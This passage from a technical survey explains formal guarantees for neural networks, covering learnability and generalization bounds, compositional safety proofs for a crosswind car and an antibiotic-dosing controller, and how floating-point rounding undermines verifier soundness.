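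0.2 × ReLU(x) + 0.4 × [ReLU(x − 0.2) + ReLU(x − 0.4) + ReLU(x − 0.6) + ReLU(x − 0.8)].

This is never wrong by more than 0.01. At x = 0.5, for example, it gives 0.26 instead of 0.25.

The construction relies on being able to evaluate x² at any point and knowing how fast it changes in between. Someone training a network to recognize stop signs has only a finite collection of labelled photographs. There are therefore three different things one might prove:

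- A suitable network exists.
- A program finds one, given a full description of the function to compute.
- A program finds one, given only examples.

### A case where existence is enough

Sometimes the existence of a good classifier guarantees that training will find one. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957, is a single unit that outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Its training program goes through the examples and corrects the weights after each mistake, adding the input to them if the right answer was "yes" and subtracting it if the right answer was "no". *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem* (Murphy, Gray and Stewart, 2017) proves in Coq that this program ends with weights that classify every training example correctly, provided such weights exist.

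The usual argument also limits the number of corrections. Suppose that some list of weights w of length 1 gets every example right with a margin of at least γ, and that no input is longer than R. Starting from zero, each correction moves the current weights at least γ further in the direction of w, so after k corrections their length is at least kγ. Each correction also follows a mistake, so it adds at most R² to the squared length, and after k corrections the length is at most R√k. Therefore kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)². If R is 1 and γ is 0.1, the program makes at most 100 corrections, and it doesn't use w to make them.

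### Stable networks that training misses

Bastounis and colleagues describe a problem for which an accurate and stable network exists, but networks trained in the usual way are unstable. A network is stable here if small changes to the examples don't make it label them wrongly.

In a typical case, the correct label depends only on the first coordinate of the input, x₁. The label is 0 for x₁ between 1/2 and 1, then 1 between 1/3 and 1/2, then 0 between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on in ever narrower stripes. Each possible example lies inside a different stripe. Its second coordinate, x₂, is a small number δ if the label is 1 and 0 if the label is 0.

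A network can therefore get every example right by computing x₂/δ and ignoring the stripes, but then anyone can change its answer by changing x₂ by δ. A network of limited size cannot use the stripes instead. Along a line, the graph of a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 10 units has at most 11 straight pieces, and the output can cross 1/2 at most once on each piece. The network can therefore follow at most 11 changes of label, and a large enough set of examples will contain more than that.

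The theorem fixes the layer sizes and a distance ε, which may be as small as one likes, and δ is smaller still. The examples come from a distribution that keeps producing new stripes. If N₁, N₂ and so on are the sizes of the hidden layers, and the number of examples is at least a certain constant times [(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^(3/2), then with high probability:

- Some network with these layer sizes labels every example correctly.
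- Every network with these layer sizes gives a wrong answer after some change smaller than ε to one of the examples.
- A larger network is correct on every example and everywhere within a small radius of it.

No training method can make a network of the original size both accurate and stable. This includes adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed examples.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that stable networks exist but that deep learning methods do not find them. This is true only because those methods fix the layer sizes in advance. No stable network of the original size exists, so a better search could not find one. The proof constructs a larger stable network explicitly by adding up trapezoid-shaped functions that equal 1 on the correct stripes. This construction uses a formula for the stripes, which a training program would not have.

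With the constants in the proof, the theorem applies to a network with a single hidden layer of 10 units only after about 144 million examples. Adding a second layer of the same size multiplies that number by 36. Instability may well begin sooner, but the proof doesn't establish when.

Another theorem in the paper concerns programs that try to compute what a network with nearly the lowest possible training error would output on the training examples. Such a program can obtain the inputs to any accuracy, but not exactly. For every such program, even one that makes random choices, there are training sets on which it fails with a probability as close to 1/2 as one likes.

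The difficulty is telling whether δ is zero. If δ is positive, however small, the formula x₂/δ fits every example. If δ is zero, every network of the given size is wrong by at least 1/2 on some example. For the reason given in the previous section, approximations cannot always distinguish the two cases, so the program can only guess.

Bastounis and colleagues justify using approximations by pointing out that computers round numbers such as 1/3. But the numbers in a stored dataset are exact fractions, and a program can check whether a fraction is zero. For ReLU networks and squared error, Tarski's algorithm could then determine the lowest possible error, but far too slowly to be useful.

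### Learning a network exactly

*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes problems that no program can solve from problems that some program can solve but no program can learn to solve from examples.

They prove that a program can compute a classifier on real inputs if and only if every class is semi-decidable. Suppose class A contains the numbers between 0 and 1, class B contains the numbers between 2 and 3, and no other inputs occur. A program then only has to check which side of 1.5 the input is on. If it must also label everything else from 0 to 3 as "neither", no program can do it, because computable functions are continuous and the label would have to jump at 1 and 2.

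The paper also states, too strongly, that no program can compute a classifier whose classes come arbitrarily close together. The classes of the previous section's classifier, with its boundary at 1/3, come arbitrarily close, but the classifier always finishes if 1/3 never occurs as an input. Whether a program can compute such a classifier depends on whether the boundary points are possible inputs.

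On a connected region, no program can always correctly tell whether an approximate classifier is wrong unless exact classification was possible in the first place. In a preprint of the same paper, Boche and colleagues (2024) concluded that digital computers cannot run the algorithms some researchers envision, which would always detect when they need a person's help. In the journal version, they rule out a guarantee only for some problems and add that nobody knows how much this limits performance in practice.

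Learning can fail even if a network computes the target function exactly. Boche and colleagues prove this for fixed layer sizes, with at least three units in the first hidden layer, and a fixed number of examples. For any program that turns that many examples into weights, there is some network with those layer sizes whose function the program cannot recover, no matter which inputs are used as examples.

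A narrow spike shows why. The function

k × ReLU(x) − 2k × ReLU(x − 1/k²) + k × ReLU(x − 2/k²)

rises from 0 to 1/k with slope k, then falls back to 0. As k increases, the spike gets lower but needs larger weights. For k = 30,000 it is only 1/30,000 high, yet some weight must be at least 100, because three units with weights up to M can produce a slope of at most 3M². A program that computes weights from real-number data is continuous. If the inputs come from a closed, bounded region and the outputs lie between 0 and 1, the weights it returns therefore stay below some fixed limit. A large enough k requires weights above that limit.

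Few users would care about missing such a spike, and the impossibility result no longer applies if they accept a small error. A program can go through all networks with given layer sizes and rational weights, testing each on the examples until one is within the allowed error on all of them. The search must end if the examples come from a network with those layer sizes.

If the weights also have a known limit, the program can guarantee accuracy between the examples. For instance, with one input from 0 to 1, three hidden units and weights up to 10, both the target and the learned network have slopes of at most 300. If they agree within 0.05 on about 6,000 evenly spaced examples, they agree within 0.1 everywhere. With two inputs, the same calculation requires more than 100 million examples. Boche and colleagues say that their search is a theoretical device and leave open whether a practical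 method could offer similar guarantees.

Quantization, which restricts numbers to a fixed grid, removes the need for a tolerance. If the data and weights are integers, the same kind of search finds a network that matches every example exactly. Boche and colleagues also prove that for each integer network there is a set of examples from which a program can recover the whole function. This result is limited because whoever picks the examples can choose an input number that encodes the weights, which the program then decodes.

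A program can also compute any classifier on a finite set of inputs by looking up each answer in a table. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the table would have about 10^1888 entries, and somebody would have to know the right label for each.

### What a generalization bound guarantees

Users mostly want to know how well a network will do on new inputs. A generalization bound limits the gap between the network's accuracy on a set of examples and its expected accuracy on new inputs, assuming that the examples and the new inputs are drawn independently from the same probability distribution.

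Suppose someone chooses a network before looking at m examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its accuracy on them exceeds its expected accuracy by more than ε is at most e^(−2ε²m). For m = 40,000 and ε = 0.0161, that is about one in a billion. This calculation is invalid if the network was trained on those examples, because training selects weights that fit them. The bound must then cover every network that training could have produced. If there are H of them, the chance is at most H × e^(−2ε²m).

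Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, checked both bounds in Coq. They applied them to networks trained with TensorFlow to recognize handwritten digits, using 240,000 examples for training and 40,000 for testing. Each network had one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units. The guarantees below fail with probability at most one in a billion.

| | 2-bit weights | 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
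| Bits needed to store the parameters | 15,944 | 127,104 |
| Accuracy on training examples | 92.5% | 95.8% |
| Accuracy on test examples | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| Guaranteed accuracy, from training examples | 77% | 53% |
| Guaranteed accuracy, from test examples | 91% | 94% |

The 2-bit network has the better guarantee from training examples because H is at most 2^15,944 instead of 2^127,104. The guarantee from test examples doesn't depend on the size of the network, but it requires 40,000 examples that weren't used in training.

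The Coq proof treats TensorFlow as an unknown function from examples to weights. The bound therefore holds for any training method but doesn't help us find a good one. The proof also takes two textbook inequalities as axioms, and an unverified script counted the correct answers.

### The assumption about the data

The Coq theorem gives the same bound for all distributions, so nobody has to know the distribution to apply it. But the theorem applies to a real dataset only if the examples were drawn independently from the same distribution as the data the network will be used on. No proof in Coq can establish this, because it depends on how people collected the data and where they will use the network.

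Bagnall and Stewart name three ways the theorem's assumptions can fail. An attacker may tamper with the training data, the examples may not be independent, or the inputs may change after deployment. If a post office installs the digit classifier in a country where people write sevens differently, the classifier's accuracy may fall far below 94% without contradicting the theorem.

Later formalizations keep this assumption and extend the mathematics. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019) formalizes a complete learning method in Lean. A decision stump answers "yes" up to some threshold and "no" above it, and a program can learn one by taking the largest "yes" example as the threshold. After 100 examples, the chance that the learned stump is wrong on more than 5% of new inputs is at most 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. This kind of guarantee is called "probably approximately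 correct" (PAC).

Counting networks fails if the weights can be any real numbers, because there are infinitely many. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, replace the count with a measure of how closely the functions in a class can match random signs. If this measure is R and the functions take values between −b and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function's average on n examples is within

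2R + b × √(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

of its expected value. For b = 1, n = 240,000 and δ of one in a billion, the second term is only 0.013, so R largely determines whether the bound is useful. Sonoda and colleagues work out R for linear predictors with limited weights.

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, used AI agents to write about 30,000 lines of Lean on sharper bounds, with about 500 hours of human supervision. They added no axioms and filled in assumptions that textbooks leave unstated. In their main application, regression, they bound the error of the function that best fits the data, but finding that function is a separate problem.

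Useful bounds on the error of large networks remain rare. According to the abstract of *Bound to Disagree*, from ServiceNow AI Research, bounds for deep learning are typically vacuous, impossible to compute or restricted to particular kinds of model. Its remedy is to train a second model that has a good bound and measure how often it disagrees with the original on unlabelled data. If the second model is wrong on at most 5% of inputs and the two disagree on at most 3%, the original is wrong on at most 8%.

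### Can a program tell whether learning is possible?

A class of yes-or-no functions is PAC learnable if some method, given enough examples, can get as close as desired to the best function in the class, whatever the distribution. Under mild conditions, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

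*Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) proves that no program can decide, for every computable class of functions, whether the class is learnable. The proof constructs a class from a program M. The class contains every function that assigns 0 or 1 to each whole number, with finitely many 1s, and assigns 0 to n whenever M has halted by step n. If M halts at step 50, the functions can differ only on numbers below 50, so the class is learnable. If M never halts, the functions can label any finite set of numbers in every possible way, so the class is not learnable. Deciding learnability would therefore solve the halting problem.

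Caro also builds a class that is learnable if and only if a given formal system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of the usual kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this class is learnable. If the system is consistent, the class contains only the function that is always 0, so learning it is trivial.

Neither result gives a reason to doubt that a particular quantized network is learnable. The 2-bit digit classifier has at most 2^15,944 possible settings, so each of its yes-or-no outputs has a VC dimension of at most 15,944.

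The definition of PAC learnability doesn't require the learner to be a program, and some learnable classes can't be learned by any program. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, also require robustness, meaning that an answer counts as wrong if any permitted change to the input would make it wrong. They construct a class that a program can learn in the ordinary sense and that some method can learn robustly, but that no program can learn robustly. This happens even when a program can decide which changes are permitted. An input may have infinitely many permitted changes, so there may be no program that can check whether a single answer is robust. The paper also gives classes that a program can learn robustly even though no program can do this check.

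## How is a proof about a network joined to a proof about the whole system?

A network that steers a car or sets a drug dose is one part of a larger system, and the safety property is about the whole system. Whether a car stays on the road, for example, also depends on the wind, the sensor and the steering. A solver like Marabou can bound a network's outputs but cannot do an induction over all future time steps. A proof assistant can, but it cannot handle large networks.

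Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide the proof between the two kinds of tool. Call the network N and the safety property of the whole system Φ. One first chooses a specification ψ for the network alone, then proves two statements:

- N meets ψ.
- For every function f, if f meets ψ, then the system with f in the network's place satisfies Φ.

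A solver proves the first statement, that N meets ψ. A person proves the second in a proof assistant, without examining the inside of N. By the BHK clauses for "for all" and "implies", a proof of the second statement is a construction that takes any function, with a proof that it meets ψ, and returns a proof that the system is safe. Applying this construction to N and the solver's proof joins the two proofs. An engineer who retrains the network has to redo only the solver's proof.

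Some automated tools follow the network and its physical surroundings together, step by step, without needing a person to write a proof. According to Daggitt and colleagues, these tools usually cover a limited period, rarely more than a few hundred time steps. Daggitt and colleagues know of one earlier attempt at the two-part approach, in which Samuel Teuber and colleagues joined the two proofs by hand, on paper.

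### A car in a crosswind

The standard example is a car on a straight road with the wind blowing across it. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, make the road 6 metres wide, so the car's position p, measured from the centre line, must stay between −3 and 3. At each time step:

1. The wind speed w changes by at most 1.
2. The car's position changes by v + w, where v is its own sideways velocity.
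3. A sensor reports the new position with an error of at most 0.25.
4. The controller reads the new report s′ and the previous report s, and the software adds the controller's output c to v.

The specification ψ is that whenever both reports lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

|c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

If the car drifts by the same amount as in the last step, its next position will be 2s′ − s. The controller has to cancel this predicted position to within 1.25.

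The controller c = s − 2s′ cancels it exactly. Suppose the car starts at rest on the centre line in still air. The wind rises to 1 and pushes the car to position 1, but the sensor reports 1.25. The controller outputs −2.5, so v becomes −2.5. If the wind stays at 1, the next position is 1 − 2.5 + 1 = −0.5.

To prove that the car never leaves the road, let q = p + v + w. This is the car's position after the next step if the wind doesn't change. The induction shows that q stays between −2 and 2.

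- At the start, q is 0.
- Suppose q is between −2 and 2. The wind changes by at most 1, so the next position p′ is between −3 and 3, which is on the road. The sensor's report is then between −3.25 and 3.25, so ψ applies.
- The new value of q is p′ + v + c + w′, where w′ is the new wind speed. Since v + w′ = p′ − p, this equals 2p′ − p + c. By ψ, c is s − 2s′ plus some r between −1.25 and 1.25. If e and e′ are the errors in s and s′, the positions cancel and leave r + e − 2e′. Its size is less than 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 2.

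The limit of 1.25 in ψ is the road's half-width of 3, minus 1 for the wind and 0.75 for the sensor. If the limit were 1.5, q could approach 2.25, and a gust could then push the car off the road.

The proof covers runs of any length. For a run of 100 steps, it applies the network's guarantee to 100 pairs of sensor reports and returns evidence that the final position is on the road. If the vehicle left the road in a recorded run although the wind and the sensor stayed within their limits, the network must have violated ψ on at least one pair of sensor reports, and an accident investigator could find that pair by checking each in turn.

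The formula s − 2s′ meets ψ perfectly, so this car doesn't need a neural network. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy and point out that a real controller also has to reach waypoints and avoid obstacles. The band of 1.25 on either side of the formula leaves some room to train a network for such goals without affecting the safety proof.

### One specification for three kinds of tool

Training software, solvers and proof assistants all need the specification, but each has its own input format. A user who writes the specification three times must rely on informal judgement that the versions agree. Vehicle consists of a small language, in which the user writes the specification once, and a compiler that translates it for each tool.

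The units also differ. The car's specification is in metres, but its network takes inputs scaled between 0 and 1. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this the embedding gap. They divide the proof into three steps instead of two. The middle step translates the guarantee about the network's scaled numbers into one about quantities people can interpret.

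Vehicle's compiler does the conversion for the solver. A sensor report s becomes (s + 4)/8, so the limits of −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. With x₀ and x₁ as the scaled versions of s′ and s, and y as the output, a violation of ψ must satisfy one of two inequalities:

- 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75
- 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25

Marabou looks for a solution to each within the input limits. If neither has one, the network meets ψ. If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back into sensor reports in metres.

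For training, Vehicle turns the specification into a loss function, a number that measures how far the network is from meeting it. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce that number. This doesn't guarantee that the finished network meets the specification, so the solver still has to check it.

For proof assistants such as Agda, Vehicle writes a file that declares the network and the property proved about it. If an engineer retrained the network after verification, the Agda proof could become invalid without anyone noticing. Rerunning the verifier, Marabou, at every check would be too slow, because Agda users often recheck their files several times a minute. Vehicle therefore stores Marabou's verdict with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the network's file. When Agda checks the proof, a macro calls Vehicle to check that the current file still matches the hash.

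### Sorting Booleans from propositions

Vehicle has only Booleans, because its designers did not want to burden machine learning users with propositions. Agda and Rocq keep the two apart, so the compiler has to decide which one each expression should become. Suppose a user defines a function `neg` that returns "not b", and uses it twice:

- in `if neg (x <= 0) then 0 else 1`
- in `neg (forall x . calc x <= f x)`, where f is the network

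The first use must become a Boolean and the second a proposition, because the proof assistant has neither the network nor the solver it would need to decide a statement about f.

Vehicle uses its ordinary type checker to decide whether each expression is a Boolean or a proposition. The compiler first replaces every Boolean operation with an overloaded one that can stand for either. It then adds two rules, that the condition of an `if` is a Boolean and that a `forall` is a proposition, and the type checker infers the other types from these. The definition of `neg` fits both types, so the type checker leaves it general, and a later pass replaces it with two functions, `negBool` and `negProp`, one for each use. If a user puts a `forall` inside the condition of an `if`, the two rules conflict, and Vehicle can report an error instead of generating invalid code.

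Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translations for training and for the solver preserve the specification's meaning. For the translation for proof assistants, the 2026 paper gives only a short pen-and-paper argument, which assumes that the type checker, the constraint solvers and the pass that makes the copies are all sound.

### Dosing an antibiotic

Daggitt and colleagues proved the car safe in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Their larger case study, done only in Rocq, concerns a device that gives repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The network takes the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a critical level.

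A dose D adds this much to the concentration after time t:

D × k_a / (V × (k_a − k_e)) × (e^(−k_e t) − e^(−k_a t))

Here k_a and k_e are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume of blood. The concentration from one dose rises to a peak at time ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e) and then falls. The specification ψ requires the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose not to exceed the critical level.

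The paper's generated Rocq file sets k_a to 4.5, k_e to 3.5, V to 10 and the critical level to 30, with doses 2 time units apart. A dose D raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415 × D, about 0.25 time units after it is given. If the concentration is already 20, the network's dose must therefore be at most about 240 to stay within the critical level.

The proof is by induction on the number of doses. Each dose is given after the previous one has peaked, so the concentration from earlier doses is already falling. After a new dose, the total concentration therefore cannot exceed the concentration at the moment of dosing plus the peak the new dose adds, and ψ keeps that sum at or below 30.

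The peak time is usually irrational, so Vehicle cannot put the exact peak into a query for Marabou. Instead, the specification contains fractions slightly above and below the two exponentials, and Rocq's CoqInterval library proves that these bounds are correct. The whole Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines and uses about 200 different library items. As far as Daggitt and colleagues know, it is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant to show that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for all time.

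They also trained a network to show that ψ can be met. If no function met ψ, the second half of the argument would be true but useless. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units, and Marabou confirmed that it satisfies ψ.

However, in the printed version, the property proved about the network is slightly weaker than the one the main theorem assumes. Marabou has limitations with strict inequalities, so Daggitt and colleagues adapted the specification before running the verifier. In the resulting Rocq file, when the concentration is between 29.7 and 30, the only upper limit on the dose is that it must be below 0.001. The main theorem assumes that the sum never exceeds 30, so at a concentration of exactly 30 the dose must be zero. A dose of 0.0009 would satisfy the condition in the file but push the peak about 0.00004 too high. The excess is medically meaningless, but the theorem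 doesn't apply to a network that gives such a dose. Raising the critical level in the theorem slightly would probably fix the problem.

The model also treats the body as a single compartment and gives the network the exact calculated concentration instead of a noisy measurement. The total in the theorem includes only the doses the device has given, so it omits any drug that was in the blood beforehand.

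### An implication without its input

The proof that every function meeting ψ keeps the car on the road is a complete construction, but applying it to the network N requires a proof of ψ(N). None of the four proof assistants receives that proof. Each has only a name for the network and a statement that the named function meets ψ.

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network is | a postulate | a parameter | a variable | an opaque function |
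| Its property is | the result of a macro that calls Vehicle | an axiom | an assumption | an axiom |
| Numbers are | fractions | real numbers | real numbers | real numbers |
| Connected to the stored verdict | yes | yes | no | no |

The Isabelle/HOL version is the closest to the BHK implication, even though Isabelle/HOL's logic is classical. Vehicle puts the network and its property in a locale, a block whose theorems hold for anything that satisfies stated assumptions. A theorem proved there is the second half of the argument, that every function meeting ψ gives a safe system. In the other three versions, the claim is about one named network, and a reader has to inspect the axioms or postulates to see that it depends on a solver.

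Daggitt and colleagues give several reasons for leaving the network outside:

- PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, has about 3,500 operators, and a trained network may have millions of weights. Earlier projects that put networks inside Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra supported only 3 operators and ran into problems of scale.
- They know of no proof assistant that can train a network with standard libraries or deploy one on custom hardware.
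- Tools built inside one proof assistant would be of no use in the others, and machine learning engineers would probably not use them at all.

Daggitt and colleagues accept that their approach adds the Vehicle compiler to the software that users must trust. They also give up reasoning about the network's internal structure, though they know of no practical case that needs it. TorchLean is an attempt at the opposite approach, in which networks are defined inside Lean.

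Agda's standard library has no standard type of real numbers, so Vehicle uses fractions in Agda instead. This is sound for ReLU networks but not for networks with operations like tanh, which can turn a fraction into an irrational number. Using fractions matters little for the crosswind proof, because the proof only adds up inequalities, which works equally well for real numbers.

The Rocq version uses MathComp Analysis, a library of classical analysis whose axioms, like Lean's, imply excluded middle. The generated dosing file contains an `if` that depends on whether one real number is less than another, which no program can decide in general. The proof also treats times before and after the latest dose as separate cases, which requires the same kind of comparison. This split into cases is probably avoidable, because the conclusion is only that one number is at most another, so the argument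 by contradiction from the section on real-number inputs would work here too.

Daggitt and colleagues chose this library because it already had the derivatives, limits and exponentials that the dosing proof needs. Imandra lacks these, so they propose a constructive library for it that represents exponentials and logarithms as sequences of fractions converging at a known rate. Every theorem would then come with a computation that users could run.

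Certificates would provide the missing proof of ψ(N). In Isabelle/HOL, a user could replace the variable with a definition of the actual network and the assumption with a checked proof. All the theorems in the locale would then apply to that network without relying on the solver. The dosing network has 192 ReLU units, only somewhat more than the 137 in the published tests of the verified Imandra checker, so the example seems feasible.

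The proof assistant would then need its own definition of the network, which the present design avoids. It would also need a proof that the certified queries, in scaled units, imply ψ in metres. Until it had both, Vehicle's conversion would still have to be trusted.

### Proofs that produce the controller

With Vehicle, training produces the controller and the proof only limits what the controller may do, but a constructive proof can also produce the controller. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) presents a logic for games between a controller, called Angel, and its environment, called Demon. The players take turns making choices, and between choices the physical system follows differential equations. A proof in the older classical version of this logic establishes that Angel has a winning strategy, while a proof in the constructive version is a program that computes Angel's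 moves. Demon's moves need not be computable, since the environment is usually not a computer.

The main example is a car that starts at rest and must stop exactly at a goal without ever passing it. Angel chooses an acceleration within the car's limits, and Demon then lets time run for between T/2 and T before Angel may choose again. Without the lower limit, Demon could make each turn half as long as the last, and the car would never arrive. The theorem requires a single strategy that reaches the goal and is also safe, so Angel can't just stay put, which would never reach the goal, or accelerate forever, which would take the car past it.

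Under the strategy, the car accelerates at a fixed rate until it could reach the halfway point within one turn. After that, the strategy calculates at each turn how hard the car can accelerate, or must brake, to be sure of stopping in time. Suppose the goal is 100 metres away, T is one second, and the car can accelerate and brake at 1 metre per second squared. At 40.5 metres the car is travelling at 9 metres per second. One more second of acceleration would take it to 50 metres at 10 metres per second, and braking from there would stop it exactly at 100. The adjustments therefore have to start no later than the 40.5-metre mark.

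An exact stop is surprising, because programs cannot always compare real numbers. The strategy avoids some comparisons by using minimums. The smaller of two numbers depends continuously on both, so a program can approximate it to any accuracy without finding out which number is smaller. If a proof cannot avoid a comparison, Bohrer and Platzer allow a small tolerance, and the car then stops within a chosen distance of the goal.

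They worked out this proof on paper. They didn't formalize the logic, partly because Coq rejects some of the definitions it needs. Bohrer and Platzer later introduced Kaisar, the first language and checking tool for such proofs, in *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems*.

A simpler game, from *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020), shows how a strategy becomes a controller. Two players, Demon and Angel, stand on either side of a cart, and each pushes or pulls with a force of 1. Demon chooses first, and the cart's velocity is the sum of the two forces. Angel can keep the cart still by always choosing the opposite force, so the proof contains the rule R = −L, where L is Demon's force and R is Angel's. Bohrer and Platzer show how to replace Angel's choice in the model with such a rule, and prove that the resulting model has the property the strategy was meant to guarantee.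 The new model has only one player, so older and more mature tools can in principle handle it.

One of those tools, VeriPhy, turns safety proofs into verified controller programs. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, VeriPhy originally used the classical logic, and later work used constructive games to make it more robust and extend it to more models.

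In these examples a person has to devise the strategy, and the proof assistant or proof checker only confirms that it works. A person can do this for a car or a cart with a few variables. For a dose that depends on five measurements, training may find a good rule that nobody would have written down, which is the main reason to accept an opaque controller.

ROSCoq, which Abhishek Anand and Ross Knepper presented in 2015, used this approach on a physical robot, a small wheeled iRobot Create. They wrote the control program in Coq, with constructive real numbers instead of floating-point ones, and ran it on the robot. The program receives a target position, calculates how far to turn and drive, and sends the robot the commands. Anand and Knepper also proved properties of the robot's motion in Coq, taking as axioms the laws of motion and the behaviour of the hardware, including its imperfections.

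## Does the proof hold for the program that actually runs?

ROSCoq's control program used the same constructive real numbers as its proof. Trained networks almost always use floating-point numbers instead, which approximate real numbers with a fixed number of binary digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits. A 64-bit number has 11 bits for the exponent and 52 for the digits. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, point out that even 0.1 and 0.2 have no exact floating-point representation.

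After each operation, the processor rounds the result to a number that fits. Just above 2^53, or about 9 quadrillion, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are 2 apart, so 2^53 + 1 rounds back to 2^53. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to show that the order of addition matters:

- (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0
- (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

With fractions or real numbers, both sums are 1. In 32-bit arithmetic the same thing already happens at 2^24, or about 17 million.

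Rounding can make a proved claim false. The earlier classifier has its boundary at 1/3 and computes the score x − 1/3, and we assume that a score of exactly zero means label B. Over the real numbers, every input above 1/3 gets label A. But the closest 32-bit number to 1/3 is about 0.333333343, which is slightly too large. If the program stores that number as its boundary and also receives it as input, the score is exactly zero and the label is B. The input is above 1/3, so it is a counterexample. In 64-bit arithmetic, the closest number to 1/3 is slightly too small, and the claim holds for every input the machine can represent.

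A verifier can avoid this mismatch by reading the boundary from the stored file, since every floating-point number is a fraction. It still has to account for rounding after each addition and multiplication, and a network may perform millions of these operations. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier, as the Imandra checker does, doesn't solve this, because the deployed network still rounds.

### Counterexamples to verified claims

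People had noticed before 2020 that verifiers occasionally gave wrong answers on large benchmarks. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports the first systematic search for such errors. Jia and Rinard trained robust networks on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier whose solver uses 64-bit floating-point numbers. They took 32 images from each dataset and darkened each one until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched within the certified distance for an image that the running network labelled differently.

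Jia and Rinard repeated the search for five ways of computing a convolution, the operation that slides a small filter across an image. All five come with PyTorch and compute the same function over the real numbers. The search found a counterexample in 82 of 320 cases. The fastest method has larger rounding errors than the others and accounts for 32 of the 82.

These images lie extremely close to the limit of what the network handles robustly, unlike most ordinary images. But Jia and Rinard prove that such images exist for every continuous network that robustly recognizes some input of a class and doesn't put everything in that class. Moving from a robust input to one the network puts in another class, the lowest score in the surrounding region changes continuously from positive to negative, so at some point it is positive but smaller than any given rounding error.

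The bound-propagation verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, so its looser bounds worked as a safety margin. Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN certify a false claim by designing the network themselves.

A safety margin can account for rounding error if someone also proves a limit on that error. If the real-number scores differ by at least 0.01 and rounding changes each by at most 0.001, the computed scores differ by at least 0.008 and the label is the same. The limit depends on the implementation, so an engineer who switches to a faster convolution needs a new limit. Jia and Rinard reject the simpler approach of verifying a network at distance 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the difference is large enough, and a network can multiply its own rounding errors by a large constant.

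Quantization is another remedy. Suppose a layer's weights and inputs are all multiples of 1/16. Every product is then a multiple of 1/256, and so is every sum of products. If the implementation's error is always below 1/512, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact result.

### A network that depends on the machine

Szász and colleagues prove more generally that a theoretically sound verifier may not be practically sound. Theoretically sound means that its bounds always contain the network's real-number output, and practically sound means that they contain every output the deployed network could produce. For the two sums above, a verifier that adds in the second order gets exactly 1, without rounding, and reports 1 as both the lower and upper bound. A machine that adds in the first order outputs 0, which is outside those bounds.

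Researchers tested existing verifiers by altering a digit-recognition network so that its behaviour depends on how the machine rounds. One version labels 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's results depend on the order in which the machine adds numbers. Run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, it labelled 0.11% of digits correctly when processing one image at a time and 98.11% when processing ten at a time.

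Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 test digits. All ten missed the change in a network that depends on precision. Of three networks that depend on the order of addition, all ten detected the easiest, four detected the next, and none detected the hardest. So none of the verifiers is practically sound, although their developers had claimed theoretical soundness for most of them.

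The hardest network gave correct labels in all eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. The verifiers' failure on that network involves an order of addition that is possible but that nobody observed. These networks were also built to deceive, so the result matters most to someone who accepts networks from strangers. Jia and Rinard's experiment is probably a better guide to networks trained in good faith, and in that experiment errors occurred only on inputs very close to the boundary.

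Bound propagation is practically sound if the machine always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order, with the same precision and rounding rules. Many machines don't have a fixed order, because they divide a sum among processors that finish at different times. The verifier then has to find the order that gives the most extreme result, a problem Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

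### One definition for running and proving

The network in a proof can differ from the running network even before rounding is considered. A PyTorch network is a Python program, but verifiers usually read an exported file in ONNX, a standard format for exchanging networks. One common export method records the operations from a single run, so it can miss branches that run didn't take. A mistake in a layer's conventions, such as adding biases along the wrong axis of a table, can also change the network while still producing plausible numbers. A robustness certificate for the resulting file may then be valid without applying to the network that runs.

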